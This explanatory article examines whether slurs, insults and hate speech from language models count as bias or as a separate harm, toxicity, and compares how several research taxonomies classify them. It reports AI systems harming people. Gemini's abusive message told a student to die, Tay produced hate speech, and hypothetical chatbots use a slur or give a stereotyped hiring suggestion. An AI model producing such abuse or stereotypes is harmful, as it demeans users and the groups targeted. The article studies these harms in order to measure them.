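# Toxicity, hate speech and bias in language models: do slurs and insults count as bias?

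## What toxicity and bias mean, and why their relation is disputed

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Some of what they produce is abusive, including insults, threats, slurs and contempt for a whole religion or people. Models also treat social groups unequally in less obvious ways, for instance by making the doctor in a story a man and the nurse a woman. Researchers usually call the abuse "toxicity" and the unequal treatment "bias", but they disagree about how the two relate. Some consider a slur the clearest form of bias. Others regard toxicity as a separate harm with its own measurements and remedies. Still others hold that whether abuse counts as bias depends on its target, or that researchers should drop the broad labels and name the specific harm.

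Part of the disagreement is about words, since "toxicity" and "bias" each have more than one definition in current use.

### Toxicity, hate speech, slurs and insults

Broadly, toxicity is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, whether or not it refers to a social group. The most influential definition comes from the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service is a toxicity classifier, a program that takes a comment from a website and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

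That definition contains no reference to race, religion, gender or any other group, and the tool's origin explains why. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) trace the tool to a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia; publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media later built it into their comment systems. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the tool, the first model scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave. This is a sensible measure for someone who runs a comment section, because racial slurs and personal insults can both drive readers away.

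Researchers then applied Perspective to language models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate models, so a definition made for comment threads became a common definition of toxic model output. The definition has weaknesses even for comments. The people who labelled the training comments could mark one as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone, whereas the published definition requires both. Toxic content also does not always drive people away. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing it from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for the service, but a decade of published results relies on its scores.

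Hate speech is narrower than toxicity in that it attacks or denigrates people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, religion or gender. Perspective has a separate "Identity attack" score that is closer to this definition, alongside scores for insults, profanity and threats. Jigsaw defines each score in one sentence but does not explain how the scores relate to toxicity as a whole. Some researchers use the identity score as a stand-in for hate speech and acknowledge that the two differ. Others report general toxicity scores as findings about hate speech, which is the practice Hartmann and colleagues criticise most sharply.

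A slur is a word that by convention expresses contempt for a social group, even when the speaker uses it casually. An insult is a disparaging remark aimed at a person, and it may or may not contain a slur. "Idiot", for example, is an insult but not ordinarily a slur. Researchers draw these boundaries less clearly. Hanbury, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) compared the definitions of abusive, offensive, toxic and uncivil comments in 23 papers and found that they overlap heavily, so two datasets with the same label may contain different kinds of comments.

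### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias" is an older word than "toxicity" and harder to define. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, started from this problem in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. According to Packt Hub's notes on the lecture, the word meant an oblique line in the fourteenth century, undue prejudice in the sixteenth, and a systematic difference between a sample and a population in the twentieth. A system can be unbiased in the statistical sense and still produce a result that a lawyer would call biased.

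Researchers who use "bias" in a social sense use it in two competing ways. In the first, bias is a difference in how a system treats groups. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Finding this kind of bias requires comparing how the system treats one group with how it treats another. The second use concerns a group's standing. The same paper defines biased language as language that creates or reinforces unequal power between people, for instance through dehumanising words. A single sentence can be biased in this sense, without any comparison to a second group.

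Authors often move between the two without notice. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the term attached to very different behaviours. Three of their examples all go by the name "racial bias":

- Word representations place names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans.
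- Programs that rate the emotional tone of a sentence give different scores when only the name in it changes.
- Toxicity classifiers rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them.

The last of these is a fault in a tool that judges toxicity, and it harms the writers whose text is judged. The word representations instead disadvantage the people the names refer to. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, found a similar confusion in work on image tagging, where "bias", "unfairness" and "discrimination" each cover several concerns.

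### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

These concerns are usually sorted into allocational and representational harms. The distinction dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented the conference paper *The Problem With Bias*, and Crawford brought it to a larger audience in the NIPS lecture. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. The lecture's hypothetical example was a bank's program that keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm arises from how a system portrays a group. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford argued that such a system helps keep certain groups subordinate because of their identity, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job. For example, Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas.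 This involved no distribution of resources, but it repeated an old way of denying that Black people are human.

Allocational harm happens at a definite moment and is fairly easy to count, while representational harm works slowly on attitudes and beliefs and is much harder to measure. This difference may partly explain a mismatch in the review by Blodgett and colleagues: 30 of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Most of the field's techniques dealt with stereotypes and other representational harms, the category that includes slurs.

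Crawford divided representational harm further, into stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation and "ex-nomination" (leaving a dominant group unnamed, as if it were the norm). Denigration is the category most relevant to slurs and insults. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes it as the use of culturally or historically derogatory language, and Bender (2020), in *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, illustrates it with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hate speech in 2016.

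The definition of representational harm that Blodgett and colleagues give includes both meanings of "bias". A system does such harm when it shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, which is a comparison, or when it demeans them, which requires no comparison. A researcher who takes bias to mean a difference can therefore accept that a slur does representational harm and still deny that it is bias.

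### How models come to produce abuse

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. If the collection contains abuse, the model learns which abusive words tend to follow which others, and whom they are used about. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, attribute both toxic language and social stereotyping in large part to training text that includes harmful language and over-represents some identities. This shared origin is one reason people group the two problems together, but it does not make them the same problem.

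Developers suppress abuse at several points. They filter the training text, often with a toxicity classifier. After the main training, they train the model further on examples of acceptable replies and on ratings of its answers, which makes abusive continuations much less probable. Many also put a separate filter between the model and the user. These steps don't necessarily remove what the model has learned about abusive language, and developers may not want them to. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that a model used as the basis of a classifier may need to recognize harmful language.

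### Four cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who lives in a certain district and it answers with a slur against an ethnic group. The answer is both toxic and hate speech. Rauh and colleagues use a slur as their example of a harm that one can identify in a single output. Anyone who reserves "bias" for unequal treatment would also need to check what the chatbot writes about other groups, because a model that used slurs against every group equally would be toxic but not biased in this sense.

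The second case is a personal insult that mentions no group. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini replied with a paragraph of abuse that called him "a waste of time and resources" and ended by asking him to die. The message addressed him as "human" and "you and only you", and mentioned no race, religion, gender or age. Reddy was not old, and only the phrase "a burden on society" could suggest contempt for old people, given the subject of the conversation.

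Some insults to individuals are much less clearly personal than Gemini's message. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes harm to how an individual is characterised from the representational harm that fairness research studies. It also examines FairPrism, a dataset for measuring stereotyping and demeaning language. FairPrism's guidelines rate an utterance as "very" demeaning if it targets a group and "somewhat" demeaning if it targets an individual whom readers may assume to be a member. The difference between personal insults and group harm is therefore a matter of degree.

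A manager might ask a model for advice on filling two posts and be told politely that women are naturally caring and would suit the reception desk. The advice contains no rude words and little that would make anyone leave a discussion, but it ascribes a fixed trait to women as such. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) describes stereotyping as oversimplified belief that reproduces a harmful hierarchy, and demeaning as casting a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. The advice fits the description of stereotyping, though it shows no open contempt.

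A gay man might describe himself in a post with an anti-gay slur. Members of many groups reclaim slurs this way, and within the group a reclaimed slur can express solidarity. The classifier Perspective scores a text without information about its author, and classifiers of this type tend to over-moderate reclaimed slurs. Reclamation does not justify a chatbot's use of the slur in its own voice, because a model is never a member of the group, as Rauh and colleagues observe.

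| Case | Toxic? | Hate speech? | Bias, if bias is unequal treatment? | Bias, if bias is harm to a group's standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur against an ethnic group | Yes | Yes | Only if other groups fare better | Yes |
| Personal insult, no group | Yes | No | Only if some groups receive more of them | No |
| Polite stereotype | Not in its wording | Usually not | Yes, if the model ascribes such traits unevenly | Yes |
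| Reclaimed slur, used by a member | Not as meant, though a classifier may score it so | No | Not in the post; possibly in a filter that removes it | Usually not |

### What depends on the classification

Whether researchers call a slur toxicity or bias affects what they measure. Those concerned with toxicity count slurs and want the count to fall, while those concerned with unequal treatment compare counts between groups. Stereotypes can be measured either way. Katzman and colleagues describe checking whether an image tagger ever applies a tag such as "girly", and whether it gives men more tags about professions and women more about appearance.

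The distinction between toxicity and bias also affects what counts as a repair. In a hypothetical case, a model produces slurs against one group in 40 of every 10,000 replies and against another group in 10. Further training cuts both figures by 90%, to 4 and 1. Toxicity has fallen, but whether bias has fallen depends on how it is measured. The difference between the groups has shrunk from 30 to 3, while the first group still receives four times as many slurs as the second. A developer who cared only about equality could also close the original gap by raising the second group's figure from 10 to 40, which nobody would call an improvement.

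Whether a harm is labelled toxicity or bias also affects who is held responsible for it. Google treated Gemini's message as a malfunction: it called the message "non-sensical", said that it violated company policy and took steps against similar outputs. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, Reddy compared the case to an electrical device that starts a fire, for which the maker is responsible. Holding the maker responsible in this way works when there is an identifiable user and an identifiable bad output. It works much less well for the courteous advice to the manager, because the women whom the advice steers towards the reception desk never see the conversation, and the manager has no complaint. That leaves the people who chose the training text or tested the model, and they will notice the problem only if looking for such patterns is part of their job.

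## Where taxonomies of harm have placed toxicity

Anyone who tests a language model for harm needs a list of harms to test for. A taxonomy of harm is such a list, sorted under headings. There are many of these taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 777 risks from 43 published documents, most less than four years old, in *The AI Risk Repository*.

Taxonomies of harm classify slurs differently. Some count a slur as a form of bias. Others put toxicity and discrimination under a joint heading, and others give toxicity a separate category, which sometimes also includes gore or advice on self-harm. Some of these differences reflect real disagreement, but many arise because the taxonomies define toxicity differently, or because one sorts harms by their cause and another by how to measure them.

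### Toxicity as a kind of bias

The fullest taxonomy of this sort comes from Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for measuring and reducing bias. Their Definition 7 describes social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural differences in power. A table then breaks this down into nine harms, two of them allocational and seven representational. Two of the representational harms concern abuse:

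- **Derogatory language** covers slurs, insults and other words that "target and denigrate a social group".
- **Toxicity** is offensive language that "attacks, threatens, or incites hate or violence against a social group". Their example is the sentence "I hate Latinos".

The definition requires a disparity, so it needs at least two groups to compare. The two entries need only one group, as the target. The mathematics in the same survey shows how far apart these requirements are. Group fairness, in Definition 5, holds when a chosen measure *M* comes out nearly the same for any two groups *G* and *G′*:

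|*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G′*)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference that the evaluator will tolerate. Let *M* be the share of a model's replies about a group that contain a slur against it. If a model produces slurs in 5% of its replies about every group, the difference is zero and the model passes, however small ε is. Yet those slurs are derogatory language, which the table lists as a social bias. A model that abuses every group equally can also pass another of the survey's criteria, invariance, which requires the output to stay the same, by some measure, when the evaluator swaps one group for another in the prompt.

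The second half of Definition 7 offers a possible solution. If a slur exists because one group long held power over another, using it may itself be unequal treatment, whatever the model writes about anyone else. The comparison would be between the groups' positions in society and would not require counting outputs. Most of the examples in the table fit the definition on this reading. The reading fits less well with the toxicity entry, which covers hatred of any "social group". Gallegos and colleagues define that term as any part of the population with a shared identity trait, so hatred of a dominant majority would qualify as toxicity even though that group has no history of subordination.

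Definition 7 lists five representational harms in brackets, but the table lists seven, adding erasure and toxicity. The difference may just be an editing slip. Slurs count as a representational harm either way, because both lists include derogatory language.

Gallegos and colleagues classify slurs under bias, but they note that the harms in the table could also come under "safety", a label that researchers often leave undefined but typically use for toxic, offensive or vulgar language. They call safety an "alternative categorization" because unsafe language is tied to the same differences in power, and they say it suits derogatory language and toxicity in particular.

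*CEB* (2024), a benchmark of 11,004 test items for fairness in language models, goes further and treats toxicity as one of only two types of bias, along with stereotyping. It defines toxicity as insulting or offensive language that attacks specific social groups or expresses hate against them. The stated reason for choosing these two is that research on bias considers them most often and most existing datasets address one or the other. *CEB* does not count unequal performance between groups as a type of bias, because stereotyping may cause it, and instead uses it as an indirect test for stereotyping.

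That practical reason is weaker for toxicity than for stereotyping. *CEB* sorts earlier datasets into a grid of five tasks and four kinds of group (age, gender, race and religion), which gives 20 cells for each type of bias. Compatible datasets filled ten of the stereotyping cells but only three of the toxicity cells, and those three came from a single dataset. To fill the remaining toxicity cells, *CEB* took items written to test for stereotypes and used GPT-4 to add toxic content about the relevant group. Many of the toxicity items are therefore stereotype items with toxic content added. This fits the view that toxicity is a harsher form of the same bias, but does little to test that view.

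The boundary between the two types is also hard to see in the benchmark's own example of toxicity, a warning to a man to make sure his future wife is "not just looking to steal your money". The warning contains no slur or swear word, and most readers would probably call it a stereotype about women.

Both taxonomies classify toxicity as a form of bias by narrowing what it means. Toxicity usually includes any rude or threatening language, but they include only toxic language directed at a group. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, which told him to die and mentioned no group, falls outside both. This narrowing is reasonable in a survey of bias, but it means that neither work supports the broader claim that toxicity in general is bias, since both leave out the toxicity for which that claim is least plausible.

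### Separate entries under a joint heading

A group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published three versions of a taxonomy that lists discrimination and toxicity as separate entries under one heading, though the heading changed with each version.

In the 2021 version, Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas and called the first "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity". Its four risks are social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, exclusionary norms, toxic language, and lower performance for some languages and groups. An exclusionary norm is an assumption that leaves some people out, such as a definition of "family" that requires a married man and woman with children.

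The four are grouped together mainly because they share a cause. Each of the six areas has a stated mechanism, and in this one the model accurately reflects natural speech, including its "unjust, toxic, and oppressive tendencies". In the misinformation area, by contrast, the model assigns high probability to false or poor-quality statements. Grouping the four by cause does not make toxic language a kind of discrimination.

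The 2021 paper does make the point less clear, because a subtitle describes the whole area as harms from "discriminatory or exclusionary speech". The entry on toxic language is much wider. According to this entry, there is no agreed definition of hate speech or toxic speech, and proposed definitions often include profanity, insults, threats and sexually explicit content as well as attacks on identity. The entry would therefore cover a swear word addressed to nobody, which is neither discriminatory nor exclusionary.

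The four entries overlap, and a slur can fit three of them. In the sample dialogue for toxic language, a model answers a harmless question with "offensive slurs". Slurs also demean social groups, which the entry on stereotypes covers as a representational harm. Reclaimed slurs such as "queer" come up under exclusionary norms too, because a model trained on the language of one period may not keep up when a community changes a word's meaning.

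A year later, the shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), renamed the area "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and changed "Toxic language" to "Hate speech and offensive language". The contents changed less than the names. The list still included profanity, insults, threats, attacks on identity and incitement to violence, but no longer included sexually explicit content or "demeaning language". The entry on stereotypes now mentioned that models learn "demeaning language and stereotypes" about marginalised groups, which moved some contempt for groups towards the discrimination side. The new area heading was narrower than its contents, since profanity and personal insults are not hate speech.

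The third version belongs to a paper on how to test AI systems that produce images, audio and video as well as text. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, combined earlier taxonomies, including their own, and arrived at "Representation & Toxicity Harms". There are now three entries:

- **Unfair representation** covers the misrepresentation, under-representation and over-representation of groups, and failure to represent them at all. It takes in stereotypes and much of what the earlier versions called exclusionary norms.
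- **Unfair capability distribution** means that a system works worse for some groups, to their disadvantage.
- **Toxic content** is content that "violates community standards", including content that harms individuals and groups or incites hatred or violence against them. The examples are gore, child sexual abuse material, profanities and identity attacks.

The 2023 heading drops "discrimination" and brings back "toxicity" with a different meaning. The entry covered language that offends, threatens or incites in 2021 and 2022, but now covers content that breaks a community's rules. This makes sense for a system that can generate a picture of an injury, but it moves toxicity further from bias than before, because a gory picture and a racial slur can break the same rule and have almost nothing else in common. All three versions place toxicity in the same area as discrimination, but the reasons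 for doing so have become weaker.

The arrangement has nonetheless spread. Slattery and colleagues wanted a single scheme for sorting all 777 risks. They started from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy because it was comprehensive and its versions were among the most cited, and they revised it wherever a risk did not fit. The first of their seven domains, "Discrimination & toxicity", is divided into unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, exposure to toxic content, and unequal performance across groups. They list hate speech as an example of toxic content, along with extremism, illegal acts, profanity, inflammatory political speech and pornography.

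Their counts give some idea of how the wider literature treats the two subjects. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation appeared in 63% of the documents, and toxic content in 34%. Only 71% covered anything in the domain, so at least 26% covered both (63 + 34 − 71), which is at least three quarters of the documents that dealt with toxic content. But nearly half of the documents that dealt with discrimination, if not more, had no item on toxic content. Some of their authors may have ignored toxicity, and others may have regarded abuse as part of discrimination. The counts cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the coders put each risk in the single category that suited it best, even where it belonged to several.

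The repository has kept the heading as it has grown. On its website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and still places toxic content in the first domain, as "AI exposing users to harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content". That definition is about users, while the definition of unfair discrimination is about the people whom a system treats unequally. If a chatbot uses an anti-Roma slur in a conversation with someone who is not Roma, the user is exposed to it, but the slur insults Roma people, who may never see the conversation and so have no clear place in a taxonomy built around exposure.

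### Separate categories

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gave the clearest methodological reason for separating toxicity from bias. The paper, from a large group at Stanford University, presented HELM, a benchmark that tested 30 language models on seven qualities: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

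In HELM, fairness concerns accuracy: does the model perform a task equally well when the text is in African-American English, or when the people in it are of another race or gender? Bias means "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", a phrase that Liang and colleagues took from the linguistic literature, and they measured it by counting words. In their worked example, a model's sentences contain five male terms and two female ones. An even split would give each gender half, so the score is the average distance from one half:

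½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) ≈ 0.214

Zero would mean perfect balance. A similar count shows whether words for professions, such as "mathematician", appear more often with one gender or race than with another.

Measuring toxicity requires no such comparison. Perspective scores each piece of generated text, and the result is the share it flags. In the illustration, it flags one completion in three, surprisingly for describing a man as the "son of an immigrant grocer". Liang and colleagues call the biases they study "distributional properties of text" and toxicity "an instance-level property". They treat toxicity as an instance harm, which an evaluator can identify in a single output, and bias as a distributional harm, which shows only across many outputs. Rauh and colleagues draw the same distinction.

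This is a good reason for using two measuring instruments, but it is less good as an account of what toxicity and bias are. The phrase "the biases we study" suggests that Liang and colleagues did not intend it as one. Some bias is visible in a single output. The 2021 DeepMind paper separates "pointwise" stereotyping, which a reader can find in one sample, from "distributional" stereotyping, such as using more passive verbs with women's names. It uses the distinction between instances and distributions to divide stereotyping into two kinds, whereas HELM uses it to separate toxicity from bias.

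Separate scores for bias and toxicity can also miss insults aimed at one group. A model might mention men and women equally often and link them equally often to each profession, but add an insult whenever it mentions a woman. Both of HELM's counts for gender bias would be zero. The toxicity score would be high, but as a single overall share it would not show that all the insults were aimed at women. To find that out, an evaluator has to break the toxicity score down by target. According to *CEB*, an earlier benchmark, TrustGPT, did this by comparing how toxic a model's outputs were towards different demographic groups.

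HELM's separation of toxicity from bias partly reflects earlier research, which had studied the two subjects in partly different communities before anyone wrote down a reason for keeping them apart. To decide what to measure, Liang and colleagues listed the qualities that different research communities already studied, starting from conferences' calls for papers. The list for the main language technology conferences included bias, fairness and toxicity as three subjects. The list for one general AI conference included bias but not toxicity, and the list for a web search conference included toxicity but not bias.

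Other benchmarks have divided bias itself. According to *CEB*, DecodingTrust (2023), a set of tests for GPT-4, assesses stereotype bias and general fairness separately. A benchmark that already splits bias in this way needs no special justification for testing toxicity separately.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) give a different kind of reason for where they place toxicity. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, they put "Hate, Toxicity, and Targeted Violence" under "Cultural Values and Sensitive Content", and have a separate category for bias, stereotypes and representational harms. They argue that what counts as sensitive depends on culture, region and language, so there can be no universal standard. Their toxicity entry is broad, including threats against individuals or groups, intrusive comments on people's bodies, violent or non-consensual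 intimate images, and "rejections of identity".

Norms of offence vary between cultures, and so do stereotypes. The 2021 DeepMind paper notes that caste underpins discrimination in India but not everywhere, and warns that some stereotypes may be discoverable only through local research. If dependence on culture were enough to exclude hate speech from bias, it would exclude many stereotypes too. "Rejections of identity" are also hard to exclude from bias, because they closely resemble what Gallegos and colleagues call erasure and count as a representational harm. The argument from culture is more convincing for profanity and sexual content, where the main question is often what a particular audience will accept.

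The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the boundary in yet another place. Its 2024 list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, has a category called "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". According to the definition reproduced in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, the category covers violent, radicalising or threatening content, recommendations to self-harm or break the law, and difficulty in controlling the public's exposure to "hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content". NIST therefore separates both hate and some stereotyping from bias, and treats them as material that the public may come across. For example, polite advice that women would suit the reception desk could fall into the same category as a threat of violence.

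A taxonomy can also classify toxicity by who is to blame. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues that divides risks into inherent ones, such as privacy leaks and invented facts, and malicious uses. The survey lists toxicity as a malicious use, together with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Malicious use accounts for some abusive output, but not all of it. Reddy was doing his homework when Gemini told him to die, and the 2022 DeepMind paper cites evidence that large models can produce offensive language after "seemingly innocuous prompts". Slattery and colleagues record intent separately from subject, so their database can include both deliberate and accidental toxicity.

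The table sets the main arrangements side by side.

| Taxonomy | Year | Heading that contains toxicity | Place of slurs | Place of insults with no group target | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2021 | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Toxic language; demeaning a group also comes under stereotypes | Toxic language | Shared cause: models reflect harmful speech in their training text |
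| Weidinger and colleagues | 2022 | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Hate speech and offensive language | Same entry | Shared cause, as in 2021 |
| Liang and colleagues (HELM) | 2022 | Toxicity, apart from bias and fairness | Toxicity | Toxicity | Toxicity is a property of single texts; the biases measured are properties of many |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2023 | Representation & Toxicity Harms | Toxic content | Toxic content, if they break community standards | Combines earlier taxonomies |
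| Solaiman and colleagues | 2023 | Cultural Values and Sensitive Content | Hate, toxicity and targeted violence | Same entry | Norms about sensitive content differ between cultures |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 2024 | Social bias (representational harms) | Derogatory language | None | Differences in power between groups; "safety" is an accepted alternative |
| *CEB* | 2024 | Bias types | Toxicity | None | Research on bias most often considers stereotyping and toxicity |
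| Slattery and colleagues | 2024 | Discrimination & toxicity | Exposure to toxic content | Same entry, as abusive content | Adapted from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy |
| NIST AI 600-1, as reproduced by IBM | 2024 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Hateful and disparaging content | Clearly included only if they threaten or incite | None in the definition |

The taxonomies differ more sharply in the column on insults without a group target than in the column of headings. Those that treat toxicity as a form of bias have no entry for such insults, and nearly all the others put them in the same entry as slurs. None of the nine gives slurs and personal insults separate entries, although the question of bias depends largely on this distinction.

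### How the categories work in use

People who assess AI systems often have to translate between these schemes. IBM's AI Atlas Nexus is a software tool that links risks in one taxonomy to their counterparts in others. Its entry for "toxic output" covers hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content, which can harm "people interacting with the model". The tool links this entry to MIT's subdomain for toxic content and to NIST's category for dangerous, violent or hateful content. A company that finds a slur in its chatbot's output could therefore report it under discrimination and toxicity in MIT's scheme, and in the same category as instructions for self-harm in NIST's.

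The separate bias category also remains in use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of which social effects developers and outside evaluators test for, takes its categories from Solaiman and colleagues. The stated aim of its category "Bias, Stereotypes, and Representational Harms" is "equal outcomes for different groups", and the usual tests it lists are for harmful associations and for words that occur together. Counting slurs is not one of the listed tests, so an evaluator who followed this description could rate a model well on bias without checking whether it produces abusive text.

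When a taxonomy puts toxicity and discrimination under one heading, a single total can conceal opposite trends in the two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported cases of harm by the repository's domains. Within "Discrimination and Toxicity", the proportion of incidents classed as exposure to toxic content has risen since 2020, while the proportion classed as unfair discrimination and misrepresentation has fallen. These are shares of reported incidents, so they may partly reflect what journalists chose to cover, and a falling share does not mean that there was less discrimination.

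## The case for counting slurs and hate speech as bias

Gallegos and colleagues and *CEB* count abuse of social groups as bias mainly by defining it that way. An argument that would justify the definition has three steps:

1. A slur ranks a social group as inferior.
2. Ranking a group as inferior is a representational harm.
3. Representational harm is one of the things that "bias" names.

If all three hold, slurs are bias, and so is any other hate speech that ranks a group in the same way.

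The claim that slurs rank people is the easiest of these to accept. Someone who uses a slur could usually have used a neutral name for the same group, and the slur adds contempt. Katzman and colleagues write that the "very purpose" of racial epithets is to belittle members of a racial group. They define demeaning a group as suggesting that its members deserve less respect than members of other groups.

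That definition compares the standing of groups, not a model's outputs. A model that writes one slur and nothing else has already put one group below others, and a model that spreads slurs evenly over all groups is still biased.

Ranking groups is closely related to representational harm, which Katzman and colleagues understand as the reproduction of harmful social hierarchies. These hierarchies cast some groups as inferior and keep them subordinate. Such harm affects the group's standing and therefore every member, including those who never see the output.

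The step from representational harm to bias is the weakest because it depends on how people use the word "bias". Usage mostly supports the step, since much of what researchers call bias research deals with representational harms. Support beyond usage comes from Katzman and colleagues, who concluded that general worries about bias and unfairness in image tagging are better understood as worries about social hierarchy. If that is right, it would be strange to study stories in which every doctor is a man but ignore slurs, which people use to treat a group as inferior. But the same conclusion is also a reason to stop saying "bias" and name the harm instead, which someone could do while accepting that slurs do representational harm.

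### How an output ranks a group

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Emily Corvi, Hannah Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research, gives the most detailed account of how this works. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's argument in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people act by speaking. Take the question "Can you pass the salt?" Its locution is the words in their order. Its illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, here making a request. Its perlocution is what happens as a result, such as the hearer passing the salt, passing the pepper or pouring the salt on the floor.

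Writers on AI often use "harm" both for what a system produces and for its effects. Corvi and colleagues use Austin's terms to separate the two. They class stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as illocutionary acts, which are performed in saying something, and harm as perlocutionary, an effect of what is said. On their account, an output does representational harm when one of its effects is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, such as one of race, gender, sexuality or religion. They define a hierarchy as a systematic arrangement that gives some people or groups more power, status, privileges, resources and opportunities than others.

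Entrenching a hierarchy takes more than mentioning a group. A question about where the local gay community likes to go "activates" the hierarchy of sexual orientations, as Corvi and colleagues put it, but does not cement it. For that, an output must also do at least one of four things:

- assert that the ranking is right ("Straight people are superior to gay people");
- justify it ("Gay people are weird");
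- encourage people to act on it ("Gay people don't belong here");
- change its composition, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

A slur fits the first of these best, since it presents a group's low position as deserved.

Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when a model generates an output, because producing a representation of a hierarchy reproduces it. Readers' beliefs or feelings may change then or later. An evaluator can therefore identify the harm easily, without showing that anybody's standing fell, but verifying it is hard. An unread slur in a log file is an awkward case for them, because they also hold that outputs get their meaning from the people who read them.

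They define the three acts by how people judge identity, both who is similar to or different from whom and who is an authentic member of a group.

| Act | Definition, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treats the trait as a sign of authentic membership | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without treating the trait as a sign of authentic membership | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
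| Erasure | Disempowers a group by ignoring or denying differences that matter socially | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

The examples come from ToxiGen, a dataset for training classifiers to detect implicit toxicity, so people who build toxicity tools and people who study representational harm evidently use some of the same sentences.

Corvi and colleagues classify slurs under demeaning, which they divide into patterns according to whether the output stigmatises a group, treats it as alien, reduces it to a few features or dehumanises it. The first stigmatising pattern is "Stigmatizes using slurs", and their example is a single ableist slur with an exclamation mark. The next is "Stigmatizes using general insult", and their example is a sentence calling the members of some group "such jerks". "Jerk" is not a slur, and the insult counts as demeaning only because it targets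 a group, so this pattern does not cover insults in general.

Corvi and colleagues also compare their scheme with two earlier lists of representational harms, one from Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis and one from Katzman and colleagues, and would reclassify several entries. Blodgett lists "lack of public participation", but this is a consequence for people's lives that nobody could detect by reading outputs alone. Corvi and colleagues treat Blodgett's "alienation", which means denying that a social category is relevant, as a pattern of erasure. Katzman and colleagues list "reifying" groups, or treating them as natural and fixed, which Corvi and colleagues regard as a result of the three acts rather than another act. They leave demeaning in place. Blodgett calls it "denigration and stigmatization", but the concept is essentially the same, so slurs are classified the same way whichever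 of these lists a researcher uses.

### Individuals and single outputs

The definitions cover an individual only if the output targets that person as a member of a group. Corvi and colleagues illustrate this with sentences from the FairPrism paper and dataset. "Women are terrible at math" is stereotyping. FairPrism also treats "Sally is terrible at math" as stereotyping, though to a lesser extent. Corvi and colleagues disagree, because Sally may not be a woman, may be a dog or a fictional character, or may simply be bad at maths. "She is stupid and worthless" is demeaning in form, but they class its effect as a "harm of individual characterization", because it involves only a local hierarchy such as a family, a workplace or a group of friends.

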